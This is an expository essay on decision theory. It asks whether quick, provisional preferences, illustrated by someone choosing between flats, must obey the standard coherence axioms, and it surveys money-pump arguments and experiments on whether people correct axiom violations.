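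In *Unfinished business*, Staffel (2025) pairs pro tem rationality with "pro toto" rationality and devotes a chapter to modelling logical learning. She may have softened her earlier claim that beliefs can only be terminal, since her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a recent article called "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?". In a related theory, Palmira (2025) holds in *The rational inquirer* that people who find that a peer disagrees with them should double-check their conclusion but may keep it as a hypothesis in the meantime. "B, for now" could be such a hypothesis about which flat to take.

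### An argument that the axioms do not apply yet

Extending Staffel's theory to preference suggests the following argument, which is not hers:

1. The coherence axioms govern only attitudes that an agent has settled on.
2. A gut preference is not settled.
3. So the coherence axioms do not govern gut preferences.

The conclusion is about what rationality requires, so gut preferences could still satisfy the axioms in practice, as they would if someone judged every flat by its size.

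Una's case supports the first premise. But it is more like the viewer's five-year sum, which has a fixed answer, than the viewer's weighing of space against quiet, which may not have one. The premise might also be true of the weighing, but Una's case gives us no reason to think so.

The word "only" also makes the first premise too strong. Pro tem rationality requires a provisional attitude to fit what the person has already considered. Suppose the viewer has noticed that A+ is just A with better windows, and she likes better windows. If she still leans towards A over A+, for no further reason, she has gone wrong, even though she is nowhere near choosing a flat. Una's case supports the weaker claim that someone in mid-deliberation may have preferences that clash because she has not yet put the comparisons together. Once she notices a cycle, she has a reason to keep thinking, but not yet a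 reason to give up any particular preference in it.

A rival theory would apply the same norms during and after deliberation. On this theory, reasoning itself produces new evidence, so Fletcher's 90% fitted the evidence she had at the time and her 2% fits the larger body she has now. A similar theory of preference would apply the axioms to the viewer's ranking at each moment, given what she has noticed so far. In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel objects that treating reasoning as a source of new evidence leads to a regress. If a justified conclusion requires an insight that one's evidence supports it, and this insight then joins the evidence, one needs a further insight that the enlarged evidence supports the conclusion, and so on without end.

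That objection is weaker against the snapshot theory of preference. It would apply there only if seeing that the reasons favour B were itself another reason to want B, which is hard to believe. Thinking also often supplies something new, such as a noisy road the viewer had overlooked or a concern for space she did not have before. The snapshot theory has trouble only when she combines considerations she already had. So the case for suspending the axioms is stronger when she is still combining those considerations than when she is still forming her priorities.

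The second premise wrongly infers a preference's role in deliberation from how quickly it forms. Staffel compares Una with a less careful student who writes out the same truth table and stops there. At that stage, Una has a provisional view, while the other student has a final answer. Someone viewing a home who thinks that it ought to feel right may likewise decide at the door and not intend to reconsider. Her preference is quick but terminal, so nothing in Staffel's theory exempts it from the axioms.

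Slow preferences can be unsettled too. In one of Staffel's cases, Claire and Mallory each work out half of a lunch bill. Claire gets $25 and Mallory gets $27, and each considers the question closed until they discover that they disagree. Each can then reasonably treat her answer as provisional until she has redone the sum, even though Claire was right. If a friend reminds the viewer that she chooses badly when tired, her considered preference for A may become provisional in the same way.

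Some preferences concern questions people have never asked themselves. Staffel counts her credence that 997 is the largest prime below 1,000 as transitional because she regards the question as open, even though she isn't trying to answer it. But someone who always walks on the left side of a street may regard the question of which side is better as neither open nor closed, so it is unclear which norms her preference falls under.

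The remaining argument is that an agent who still regards a choice as open need not yet satisfy every axiom, whether she formed her current ranking in a second or an hour.

### When there is no time to finish

Suppose another couple will take flat B at noon. At five to twelve the viewer, still undecided, signs the lease. Her lean has determined where she will live for a year, just as a settled preference would have. If the axioms matter because incoherent preferences lead people into choices that leave them worse off, as money-pump arguments claim, then they should apply to any lean she acts on, whether or not she feels settled.

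Staffel discusses the same situation for belief. In another version of the exam, Una runs out of time after the truth table and writes "tautology" because she is 80% confident. People also act on provisional views when they can't solve a problem, or when the action would do little harm however the reasoning turns out. For example, Fletcher can keep Fred away from the evidence before she knows whether he is guilty. Staffel cites a theorem by I. J. Good, which says that decisions have higher expected utility when they take in all the available evidence, provided that obtaining and processing it takes no time or other resources. This helps explain why people prefer to finish thinking before they act, but the condition isn't met at five to twelve, when time is short.

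One reply is that acting does not close the question. Una may finish her proof at home, and the viewer may lie awake wondering about A. But these examples only describe how the two regard the question afterwards, and the objection was about the consequences of acting.

A better reply is that someone who knows she is undecided has reason to act differently from someone who has decided. She can ask for another day, put down a refundable deposit or take a shorter lease. Whether any of these is worth doing depends on how likely her provisional ranking of A and B is to change, as well as on the ranking itself. This reply fails once her only options are to sign or walk away.

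Even then, a single rushed choice between A and B cannot violate transitivity, which concerns three comparisons. The objection holds when someone acts on several unsettled preferences in a row, because a cycle among three hurried preferences can cost her as much money as a cycle among three considered ones. But the remedy it supports is to stop trading on those preferences. The viewer can notice a cycle in her leanings, refuse to pay for any swaps and keep thinking.

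### Commitments, and reasoning from one preference to another

The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished an agent's commitments from her performance, which is how far she fulfills them. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows, although nobody could list them all. Levi held that principles of rationality specify commitments. A person who falls short of hers has a reason to do better where she can, perhaps through training or by using a calculator.

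On this view, the axioms apply to the viewer from the beginning. If she has resolved to take whichever flat leaves her with more money, she is already committed to the cheaper one, and leaning towards the more expensive one is a failure of performance. Staffel would allow that the same lean could be fully rational for the stage she has reached. Both could agree that she should add up the figures next. But Levi's distinction gives less guidance when she is weighing space against quiet, because she may have no commitment to either flat until she adopts some trade-off between them. Levi accepted that people may have to choose without having resolved conflicts between their values.

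If the axioms apply to her, can she use them to correct her preferences? John Broome has asked whether people can reason from preferences to preferences at all. Beliefs offer a clear model of reasoning. The viewer can say to herself that A+ is quieter than A and A is quieter than B, so A+ is quieter than B. She reasons with the contents of her beliefs and arrives at a new belief.

Now suppose that she prefers B to A+ and A+ to A, but has no preference between B and A. She can reason that, because she has the first two preferences, transitivity requires her to prefer B to A. This reasoning is about her attitudes, and its conclusion is a belief about what rationality requires. She might accept that belief and still feel no preference for B over A. If this is the only kind of reasoning available, she can use transitivity to check her preferences, but she can't reason her way into satisfying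 it.

The difficulty disappears if preferring B to A is the same as judging that B is better than A. She can then reason that B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, so B is better than A. In drawing that conclusion, she forms the preference she was missing.

### Are preferences judgements?

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley argues that a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, all things considered. On this view, someone deliberating about flats is mainly trying to work out which one is worth having, rather than looking inward to find out what she desires. Rationality can then require only that her judgements be consistent with each other and that she choose in line with them. Thoma (2019) sets out and criticises this position in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*.

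On this view, whether a gut lean counts as a preference depends on whether judgements must be conscious. Thoma finds support for both answers in Bradley's work. He suggests in one place that they need not be, but much of his book treats preferences as incomplete where people have not made up their minds, sometimes because they have never thought about the matter. If judgements must be conscious, the viewer who leans towards B without having reached a verdict has no preference between A and B. But Bradley also allows an outside observer to treat preferences as desires, which need no conscious judgement, so an economist watching her could say that she prefers B.

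Thoma objects that an overall judgement is an attempt to sum up a person's reasons and adds no new reason of its own. Suppose someone buying a boat cares about its price, performance, looks and durability. One boat is excellent in all these respects and another is dreadful, but she has formed no overall judgement. According to Thoma, she would plainly be irrational to buy the dreadful boat, yet if only overall judgements constrain her choice, nothing rules it out. Even if she had mistakenly judged the dreadful boat to be better, she should still buy the excellent one.

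Bradley could not easily treat her attitudes to these features as further preferences. She may like mahogany in a boat and still dread owning a mahogany boat, because she could probably get one only by going bankrupt or buying one that leaks. Her liking counts in favour of any particular mahogany boat, while her dread concerns all the ways she might come to own one.

Thoma therefore proposes that preference tracks what all the agent's relevant attitudes support, whether or not she has made that judgment. Her preference is the verdict she should reach if she deliberated ideally from her own reasons. Thoma leaves open how those reasons combine. If we assume that the viewer's concerns combine as a weighted average of space and quiet, we can compare the two accounts directly.

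| The viewer at the door | If preferences are conscious judgements | If preferences track her reasons (Thoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards B with no verdict; her concerns give space a weight of 0.4 | No preference between A and B | Prefers A, by 6 to 5 |
| Leans towards B with no verdict; her concerns allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | No preference between A and B | No preference between A and B |
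| Has judged B better overall; her concerns give space a weight of 0.4 | Prefers B | Prefers A, and has judged wrongly |
| Has never compared A+ with A; cares at least a little about quiet | No preference between A+ and A | Prefers A+ |

Thoma's account makes gaps rarer, because they remain only where the agent's reasons don't settle the matter. It also makes the axioms apply early. With any fixed weight, the scores put all the flats in a single order, so completeness and transitivity hold before the viewer has thought about anything. But the ranking that satisfies them is not her gut preference. In the top row of the table, she "prefers" A even though she is about to sign for B.

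This works only if the viewer already has settled concerns for deliberation to track. In experiments by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, people's ratings of job offers' features shifted to support whichever offer they were coming to favour. If deliberating can raise the viewer's weight on space to 0.6 after a sunny visit and lower it to 0.4 after a rainy one, ideal deliberation may have no single result. Thoma can count this as an indeterminate case, but such cases may be more common than she expects.

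We may not be able to tell from observed choices which account is right. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz compares two models of a person whose choice shifts when an inferior option is added. Suppose the viewer slightly favours B over A+, but switches to A+ when A is added because A+ clearly beats A. In a model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, she has a stable, coherent ranking but gets only noisy readings of it, and comparing A+ with A gives her some evidence of how much she values A+. In the other model, which Aronowitz adapts from work by Thomas Icard, there need be no ranking behind the noise, because her preference is her disposition to produce these varying readings.

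The two models use the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but the viewer's preferences are coherent in the first and may not be in the second. Aronowitz argues that almost every theory of approximately rational agents has a rival of this kind. Anyone who claims that the axioms hold, or fail, before deliberation must therefore specify which part of the viewer's mind they mean. A letting agent forecasting what she will sign at five to twelve needs to know her lean, while a friend advising her the night before would do better to ask how much she minds noise.

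## The standard axioms, one by one

Writers defend the four axioms on different grounds, and a defence that works for a settled ranking may not work for a lean. Their favourite argument is the money pump, which is meant to show that someone who breaks an axiom would knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free. A Dutch book argument is meant to show that she would accept bets that together lose money however events turn out. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and something close to one for Continuity.

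### Completeness

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Yet von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced it by imagining a person with "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events, as Cailloux and Destercke recount in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017). Cailloux and Destercke propose a testable version of this idea, in which a person prefers X to Y if she feels drawn to X, and if the attraction lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in presentation.

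By that standard, preference reversals like those with bets and jobs reveal gaps. Cailloux and Destercke add a case about a polluted beach. Amos Tversky and colleagues found that 48% of people chose a full clean-up over a cheaper partial one, but when other people named a figure that would make the two plans equally good, only 12% of their answers favoured the full clean-up.

The small-improvement test is a more direct way to find a gap. Suppose the viewer looks at A and B and prefers neither. She may rank them equal or have no ranking of them. She then sees A+. If she ranked A and B equal, the windows should make her prefer A+ to B. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, she did not rank A and B equal.

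With a fixed weight of 0.5 on space, A and B tie at 5.5 and A+ scores 5.75, so A+ wins. But suppose any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is consistent with her concerns. At 0.4, A+ beats B by 6.3 to 5, and at 0.6 it loses by 5.2 to 6, so the better windows are not enough to make A+ beat B at every weight in that range. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) runs the same test on bundles of apples and oranges, and points out that having several objectives does not by itself create a gap. A viewer who cares about both space and quiet can still rank every flat if she has a fixed rate of exchange between them.

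The test relies on transitivity. A viewer might rank A and B equal, rank A+ and B equal, and still prefer A+ to A. She would have an opinion on every pair, yet her answers would match those of someone with a gap in their preferences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They add that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice. That seems right for the flats, since the viewer can rule out A, because she prefers A+ to it, and take either A+ or B. A simpler worry is that, at the door, she may not have noticed the windows.

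Forced choices hide such gaps, because people answer anyway. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes models in which a person first discards every option that another one beats, then picks from the rest by some secondary criterion, often partly at random. Cailloux and Destercke mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to infer a gap when someone will pay a little to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay. But a viewer who leans strongly towards B may also pay for another day if she suspects she will change her mind, so for first preferences this method detects unsettled leans as well as missing ones.

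One argument for closing the gap is a money pump. Suppose the viewer has reserved A and has no preference between A and B, even if either carries a fee of $10 or $20. An agent offers to swap A for B, and then B for A with a $10 fee. She has no objection to either swap, but if she accepts both, she ends up with her original flat and is $10 poorer. Gustafsson concedes that this pump is weak. Nothing compels the viewer to make the second swap, and a cautious person would refuse the first, because it cannot lead to anything she likes better than A and might lead to something worse.

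He therefore builds a pump that turns her caution against her. She knows that the following offers will come in this order, and that accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Keep A and pay $10.
2. Keep A and pay $20.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $10.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps A for free. We can work out her choices by starting from the last offer. At offer 4 she might accept or refuse, since she has no preference between keeping A and taking B with a fee. So refusing offer 3 risks leaving her with B and a fee instead of B without one, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. Being cautious, she accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between A with a $20 fee and B, and she might choose either. So refusing offer 1 risks a $20 fee and again cannot lead to anything she prefers. She accepts offer 1 and pays $10 to keep a flat she already had.

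The argument assumes that only the options still open to the viewer should matter at each step. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes this assumption and proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, if the viewer has refused B, she will not later accept B with a fee. So she can safely refuse the first two offers, take or leave B at the third, and never pay. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen (2023) worked out a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps in general.

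Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which she sticks to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it, and agrees that it would block his pump. He objects that by offer 4 she can no longer have B without the fee, so her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost and shouldn't stop her now. The natural reply is that she has no preference between the two remaining options, so she can let the earlier refusal decide without giving up anything she prefers, and doing so saves her from a loss. It is hard to see why that would be irrational.

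Some writers think such policies in effect complete the ranking. *Why not subagents* claims that an agent whose strategy is not dominated (no other available strategy is sure to do better) must be maximising a utility function. Thornley replied that the argument considered only one short-sighted trading rule. His own policy makes the viewer's choices within one series look more like those of someone with a full ranking. But if another agent offers her a fresh choice between B and A with a fee, she can still take either, so her choices depend on her history in a way that a complete ranking would not allow.

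*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. The viewer's preferences meet this requirement because she could rank B above both versions of A, below both, or between them, as long as A+ stays above A.

Even if the pump succeeds, the viewer's preferences can be complete without her having compared every pair of flats. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them, just as a calculator stores a method for adding rather than a list of sums. This answers the objection that nobody can rank everything, but it leaves open how long the comparison should take. The viewer ranks B higher if she compares the flats for a second and A higher if she compares them for an hour, and a one-second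 comparison of two flats that differ in a dozen ways may give no ranking. So the argument does not show that *first* preferences are complete.

### Transitivity

A person's quick judgments can form a cycle when the person counts advantages but ignores how large they are. Suppose the viewer also cares about light, and a third flat, C, comes onto the market.

| Flat | Space | Quiet | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
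| A | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If she favours whichever flat is better on more features, she prefers B to A for its space and light, C to B for its quiet and light, and A to C for its space and quiet. Say she has reserved A, the agent charges $20 a swap, and each preference is worth more than $20 to her. She pays to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She now has the flat she started with and $60 less.

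Wolfgang Schwarz presents this argument in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, with each trade priced at a penny, and warns that the simple version has a serious flaw. Gustafsson explains that one problem is foresight. A viewer who knows all three offers in advance can see that once she holds C, she will pay to return to A. Swapping B for C would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers B. So she stops at B, having paid $20 for a flat she likes better than her original one.

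Gustafsson repairs the argument by asking for the money first. The viewer holds A and knows all the offers in advance. She can pay $20 to keep A and end the matter. If she refuses, she is offered C, and if she refuses that too, she is offered B. She would accept B, because she prefers it to A. When offered C, she is therefore choosing between C and B, and would take C. So at the start she is choosing between C and keeping A for $20. She pays the $20, though she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

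Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference. It doesn't apply to a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair, but prefers three lumps to one. Gustafsson extends the argument to such cases by building gambles out of the three options, so that the person's preferences over the gambles form a strict cycle. But this extension assumes Completeness, so anyone unconvinced by his pump for Completeness has an argument against strict cycles but not one for full transitivity. Gustafsson also argues, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that when someone is torn between careers in law and as a clarinettist, it matters whether her ranking has a gap or it is indeterminate which ranking she has.

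Another response lets the viewer keep her cycle and changes how she chooses. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, considers a rule that forbids choosing an option if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. A beats A with a fee in both ways, so the rule forbids paying the fee but allows A, B or C. If the viewer applies the rule to the whole series of offers, she avoids the pump, but she must sometimes refuse a swap she would prefer to make. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. Thoma defends the rule by arguing that someone with a cycle has to do this anyway, because in a single choice among A, B and C she will prefer some other flat to whichever she takes.

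The viewer's rule has a simpler fault. It counts features and ignores the size of each advantage, so A's one-point lead over C on space counts for as much as B's five-point lead over A. Adding up the scores gives A 13, B 17 and C 16, and any other fixed weights would also put the flats in a single order. Thoma observes that preferences between options usually come near the end of deliberation and can misrepresent what a person cares about. The viewer's cycle misrepresents what she cares about if she cares how much space she gets, and not just which flat has more. The pump gives her a good reason to replace the counting rule before she trades on it, but it is not evidence that people's quick rankings are transitive.

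### Independence

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of Independence in 1953. *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a version with modest prizes.

| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | Certain |
| 1B | $27,000 | 33 in 34 |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% |
| 2B | $27,000 | 33% |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But 2A is a 34% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B, because 0.34 · 33/34 = 0.33. Both add the same 66% chance of nothing, which under Independence should not change the preference. No utilities fit both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring 1A means that *u*($24,000) is greater than 33/34 · *u*($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 · *u*($24,000) > 0.33 · *u*($27,000), so 2A should be preferred to 2B.

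Yudkowsky turns the pattern into a money pump that costs the player two pennies. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the payout at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000, while setting B pays $27,000 with a probability of 33/34. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player faces 2A and 2B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 12, she faces 1A and 1B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A. If the die shows more than 34, she loses only the first penny, but she still gets nothing for it.

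A player who foresees this can leave the switch at A, but Gustafsson's version works even on a player with foresight. Adapted to this game, it starts with the switch at B, and before noon the operator offers to lock it there for a penny. If she declines and the die shows 34 or less, he will offer to move it to A for free, and she knows that she will accept. Declining the lock therefore amounts to choosing 2A, while buying it gives her 2B minus a penny. She prefers 2B, so she buys the lock. Yet she could have kept the switch at B for free by declining both offers.

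Obeying Independence also keeps someone who trades only for lotteries she prefers from ending up back where she started at a certain loss. This follows from Stuart Armstrong's proof in *Money pumping* that each such trade leaves her better placed after at least one outcome of the next draw.

According to *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin 2018), Allais intended the example as an argument about "the rational man", not the "real man", so he wasn't trying to document a common mistake. In his favor, a sure $24,000 differs from a very likely $27,000 because nobody who takes the sure amount can end up with nothing. The money-pump objection is that someone who values certainty this way must either pay to restrain her later self or abandon plans she made in advance, though a person might knowingly accept that real disadvantage.

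This dispute concerns people who understand the lotteries. At first glance, a player may notice only that 33% is close to 34% and that $27,000 is more than $24,000. She has not multiplied 0.34 by 33/34, so she has not seen that the two choices are related. Her answers violate the axiom, as those of Allais's rational man do, but they don't express a considered view about certainty. She would still lose pennies to the pump, but that doesn't show whether she would defend her answers after doing the multiplication. People differ on this, and Savage, for one, revised his answers.

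### Continuity

When the viewer ranks B first, A+ second and A last, Continuity requires some lottery between B and A to be *exactly* as good to her as A+. Suppose it is the one with a 25% chance of B. The other axioms then require her to prefer the lottery to A+ if the chance is 26%, and A+ to the lottery if it is 24%. But someone standing in a doorway might know that she would take the lottery at 90% and refuse it at 5%, and have no idea what she would do across a wide range in between, including at 20% or 40%.

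Gustafsson uses a weaker form of the axiom, which the viewer satisfies. It says only that some lottery between B and A is better than A+ and some other lottery between them is worse. This form doesn't require an exact match by itself, but it does when combined with Completeness and the other axioms. The precision in effect comes from Completeness, which requires her to rank every lottery in the band as better than A+, worse or equal. Given the other axioms, the ranking must then change at a single chance of B.

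Someone breaks even the weaker form if she prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the extra bar. Gustafsson argues that she would pay some fixed amount, say $1, to remove a chance of death, whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. A seller could therefore collect the dollar in return for almost nothing. Gustafsson admits that this is not quite a money pump, because she gets something for her dollar, and that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could keep for free.

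A snap reaction to the word "death" may well have this form. But most people would cross a road to buy chocolate, so the reaction probably reflects how they respond to the question more than how they trade off risks. However, the argument against infinite aversions doesn't support exact comparisons between flats. The viewer has no infinite aversion to anything on offer, but she hasn't worked out what A+ is worth to her.

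### How much a sure loss can establish

In 2017 the researcher Abram Demski sorted such axioms by the kind of support they have, because he eventually wanted to adapt decision theory to agents with limited computing power. In his view, an axiom has the strongest support if breaking it leads to a sure loss, and weaker support if breaking it only seems intuitively wrong. Structural axioms, which are needed only for the proof, come last.

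He put Transitivity in the strongest group because of the money pump, and Independence in the intuitive group, though he suspected that a sure-loss argument for it existed. Continuity struck him as structural because it seems compelling only to someone who already expects the theory to produce utilities. His treatment of Completeness is inconsistent. He called it structural when discussing von Neumann and Morgenstern, because most decision theorists require only coherent extendibility. But for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, whose axioms combine Completeness with Transitivity, he put it in the intuitive group without explaining the change. The difference matters for first preferences because, if Completeness is structural, a viewer who has not yet ranked A and B has done nothing wrong.

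In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski then tried to derive as much as he could from sure losses alone. He imagines a bookie who offers an agent sets of options, always including the one she currently holds. The options can include money and contracts that pay out if some proposition is true. After the trading, the bookie tests propositions and settles the contracts. A generalised Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that never leaves the agent better off than her starting option would have, and leaves her worse off for at least one outcome of the tests.

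An agent who is immune to Dutch books must value "A or B", when A and B are mutually exclusive, somewhere between A and B. If she valued it more than either, a bookie could charge her a fee to swap B for "A or B" and then test which one it was. She would end up with just A or just B, minus the fee, and would wish she had never traded. Similar arguments yield the laws of probability and the rule of expected utility.

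Probabilities and utilities can therefore represent any agent who is immune to generalised Dutch books, but the numbers may be nonstandard because the argument has no counterpart to Continuity. A probability may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and one utility may be infinitely greater than another. With an infinitely bad utility for dying, the theory can represent the chocolate lover who will accept no risk of death. Demski also proves the converse, that any agent with such a representation can extend her preferences to money and contracts in a way that avoids Dutch books.

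Demski assumes completeness at the start, before introducing a bookie. He describes the agent by a choice function, which takes a set of options and returns those she might choose. It must always return at least one, he argues, because she has to make a choice. If it returns both A and B, she counts as indifferent. Demski also assumes that when she might choose either of two options, subtracting any amount of money from one makes her reject it. This is false of anyone who fails the small-improvement test when the improvement is cash. The theorem therefore rules out gaps by assumption and gives a viewer who has one no reason to get rid of it.

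Demski was uneasy about his list of assumptions about money. He also doubted the requirement in most money pumps that the agent consider only the current offer, as if she had forgotten her previous choices. He noted that an agent who understands the game might notice the pump and refuse further trades. He cited work by John Quiggin in which the bookie must keep all his earlier offers open. This blocks the money pump for Transitivity, but money pumps can still be used to establish some other constraints.

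### Stopping to think before the losing trade

A viewer who notices a cycle in her preferences can stop trading and keep thinking, so perhaps a money pump shows only that it is a mistake to habitually act on each first preference as soon as it is relevant.

How early she must stop depends on when the losing trade comes. In the simple three-swap pump, she can stop after paying $40 and keep C, which is at least a different flat from the one she started with. When the agent asks for $20 up front, the first trade is the losing one, so she must stop before making any trade. She can do that if she knows the offers, as Gustafsson's arguments require. But she also needs a cue that this offer deserves thought, and a person who pays small fees out of habit will not stop.

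Gustafsson argues that if agents have to adopt new preferences to avoid the pump, their original ones look irrational. This is a strong point against someone who still endorses a cycle after careful thought, but it is much weaker against a first preference, which a person holds on the understanding that thinking may change it. Gustafsson's decision problems also keep the agent's preferences fixed throughout, so they leave out the openness to change that distinguishes a lean from a settled ranking. If a person's preferences are still cyclic after she has thought about them, the pump applies fully, but by then they are her considered preferences.

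The more serious difficulty is that thinking takes time and effort. Gustafsson notes that one can attach a high enough cost to revising one's preferences to make revision unattractive. Suppose an hour's thought would cost the viewer $50 in lost wages and the agent wants $20. She would save money by paying him. Gustafsson would still fault her preferences, because he holds that someone's rationality should not depend on which situations she happens to face. That standard seems too severe for someone with limited time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Bales (2023) that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. If agents who run money pumps are rare, the viewer may do better to tolerate a few inconsistent leans than to spend her time removing them.

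A money pump therefore doesn't settle whether to change the inconsistent preferences or the habit of trading on them. If the preferences form a considered ranking, there may be no further thinking to do, and changing the ranking is often the obvious remedy. If they are first preferences, changing the habit is usually enough, provided the viewer notices the problem in time and the sum at stake is worth an hour of her attention.

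## What people do when their first choices break an axiom

When Allais put his lotteries to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage gave the common pair of answers, which violates Independence. Afterwards he pictured the lotteries as draws from a hundred numbered tickets. In the version with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000, tickets 35 to 100 win nothing in either of the long-odds lotteries, so only the first 34 matter, and these offer the same choice as the short-odds lotteries. Savage concluded that he should answer both questions the same way and switched one answer. "In reversing my preference", he wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote this remark at the head of *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

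If Savage was typical, people break the axioms by accident and would correct their choices once they noticed. The axioms could then describe considered preferences even though first choices violate them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) traces a test of this idea to the economist Itzhak Gilboa. In 2010, he proposed that researchers show people an axiom and what it implies for their own choices. People who then change their choices regard the original ones as irrational. Those who understand the axiom but keep their choices give us a reason to doubt that it is the right standard for them.

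### Arguing with people about their choices

Kenneth MacCrimmon tried something similar in 1968. He gave people decisions designed to produce axiom violations, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that his participants tended to find transitivity compelling and wanted to correct violations of it. They also criticise the early studies for small samples, weak or absent incentives, and discussions that the experimenter steered. Participants may change an answer out of politeness after an expert explains why it was a mistake.

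In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence which says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. After participants chose, those who had violated the principle read Savage's argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument against it. Everyone then chose again, and violations were still the most common pattern. The study had only 29 participants, and no money was at stake.

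A modern re-run dealt with both problems by having 147 people choose for real money. Before reading an argument, 60 of them violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did. But 32 of the original 60 violators had switched to Savage's view, and 33 of the 87 people who had obeyed the principle now violated it.

The kind of violation also changed. At first, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern, which favours safety only when one option is close to certain, and the reverse pattern, which nobody seems to defend. After the arguments, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. So reading an argument mostly removed violations that have no rationale and added to those that have one. Each person read only one side, so the figures measure how persuasive each argument was by itself, but not what people would conclude after weighing both.

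### Letting people pick their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck took the experimenter's argument out of the procedure. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow, and only later showed them where they had broken those rules. Two of the rules were Transitivity and Independence. The other four were:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: someone who chooses X from X, Y and Z also chooses X when only X and Y are available.
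- *First-order stochastic dominance*: if, for every sum of money, X offers at least as good a chance as Y of winning more than that sum, she chooses X.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with some other component does not change which she chooses.
- *Consistency*: if she chooses X over Y once, she always does.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries worth up to $30. They could have the rule determine a choice or make that choice themselves. Suppose a participant chose to follow Transitivity, then picked X over Y and Y over Z. If that question determined her pay, she would automatically get X rather than Z. This gave people a reason to reject rules they didn't agree with.

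Some people might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of Transitivity, for instance, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A.

Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries, including many choices that earlier research had found to cause violations. Finally, the screen showed them each conflict between a rule they had picked and their lottery choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

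| Axiom | Picked the axiom | Picked its opposite | Conflicts with the axiom | Changed lotteries to fit it | Dropped it | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
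| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the lotteries, or changed the lotteries in a way that still broke the rule.)

People who picked an axiom as one they wanted to follow did not follow it more often than others. They violated it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who did not pick it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

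Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time and dropped the axiom 13% of the time. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rules, they changed the choices 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as violations that people themselves regard as mistakes, but they caution against concluding that violations are mistakes in general.

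The pooled figure depends on how many questions tested each axiom, and stochastic dominance alone accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts. If every axiom is weighted equally, people changed their lotteries about 57% of the time. The most interesting result is how much the rate varied by axiom, from 29% to 79%.

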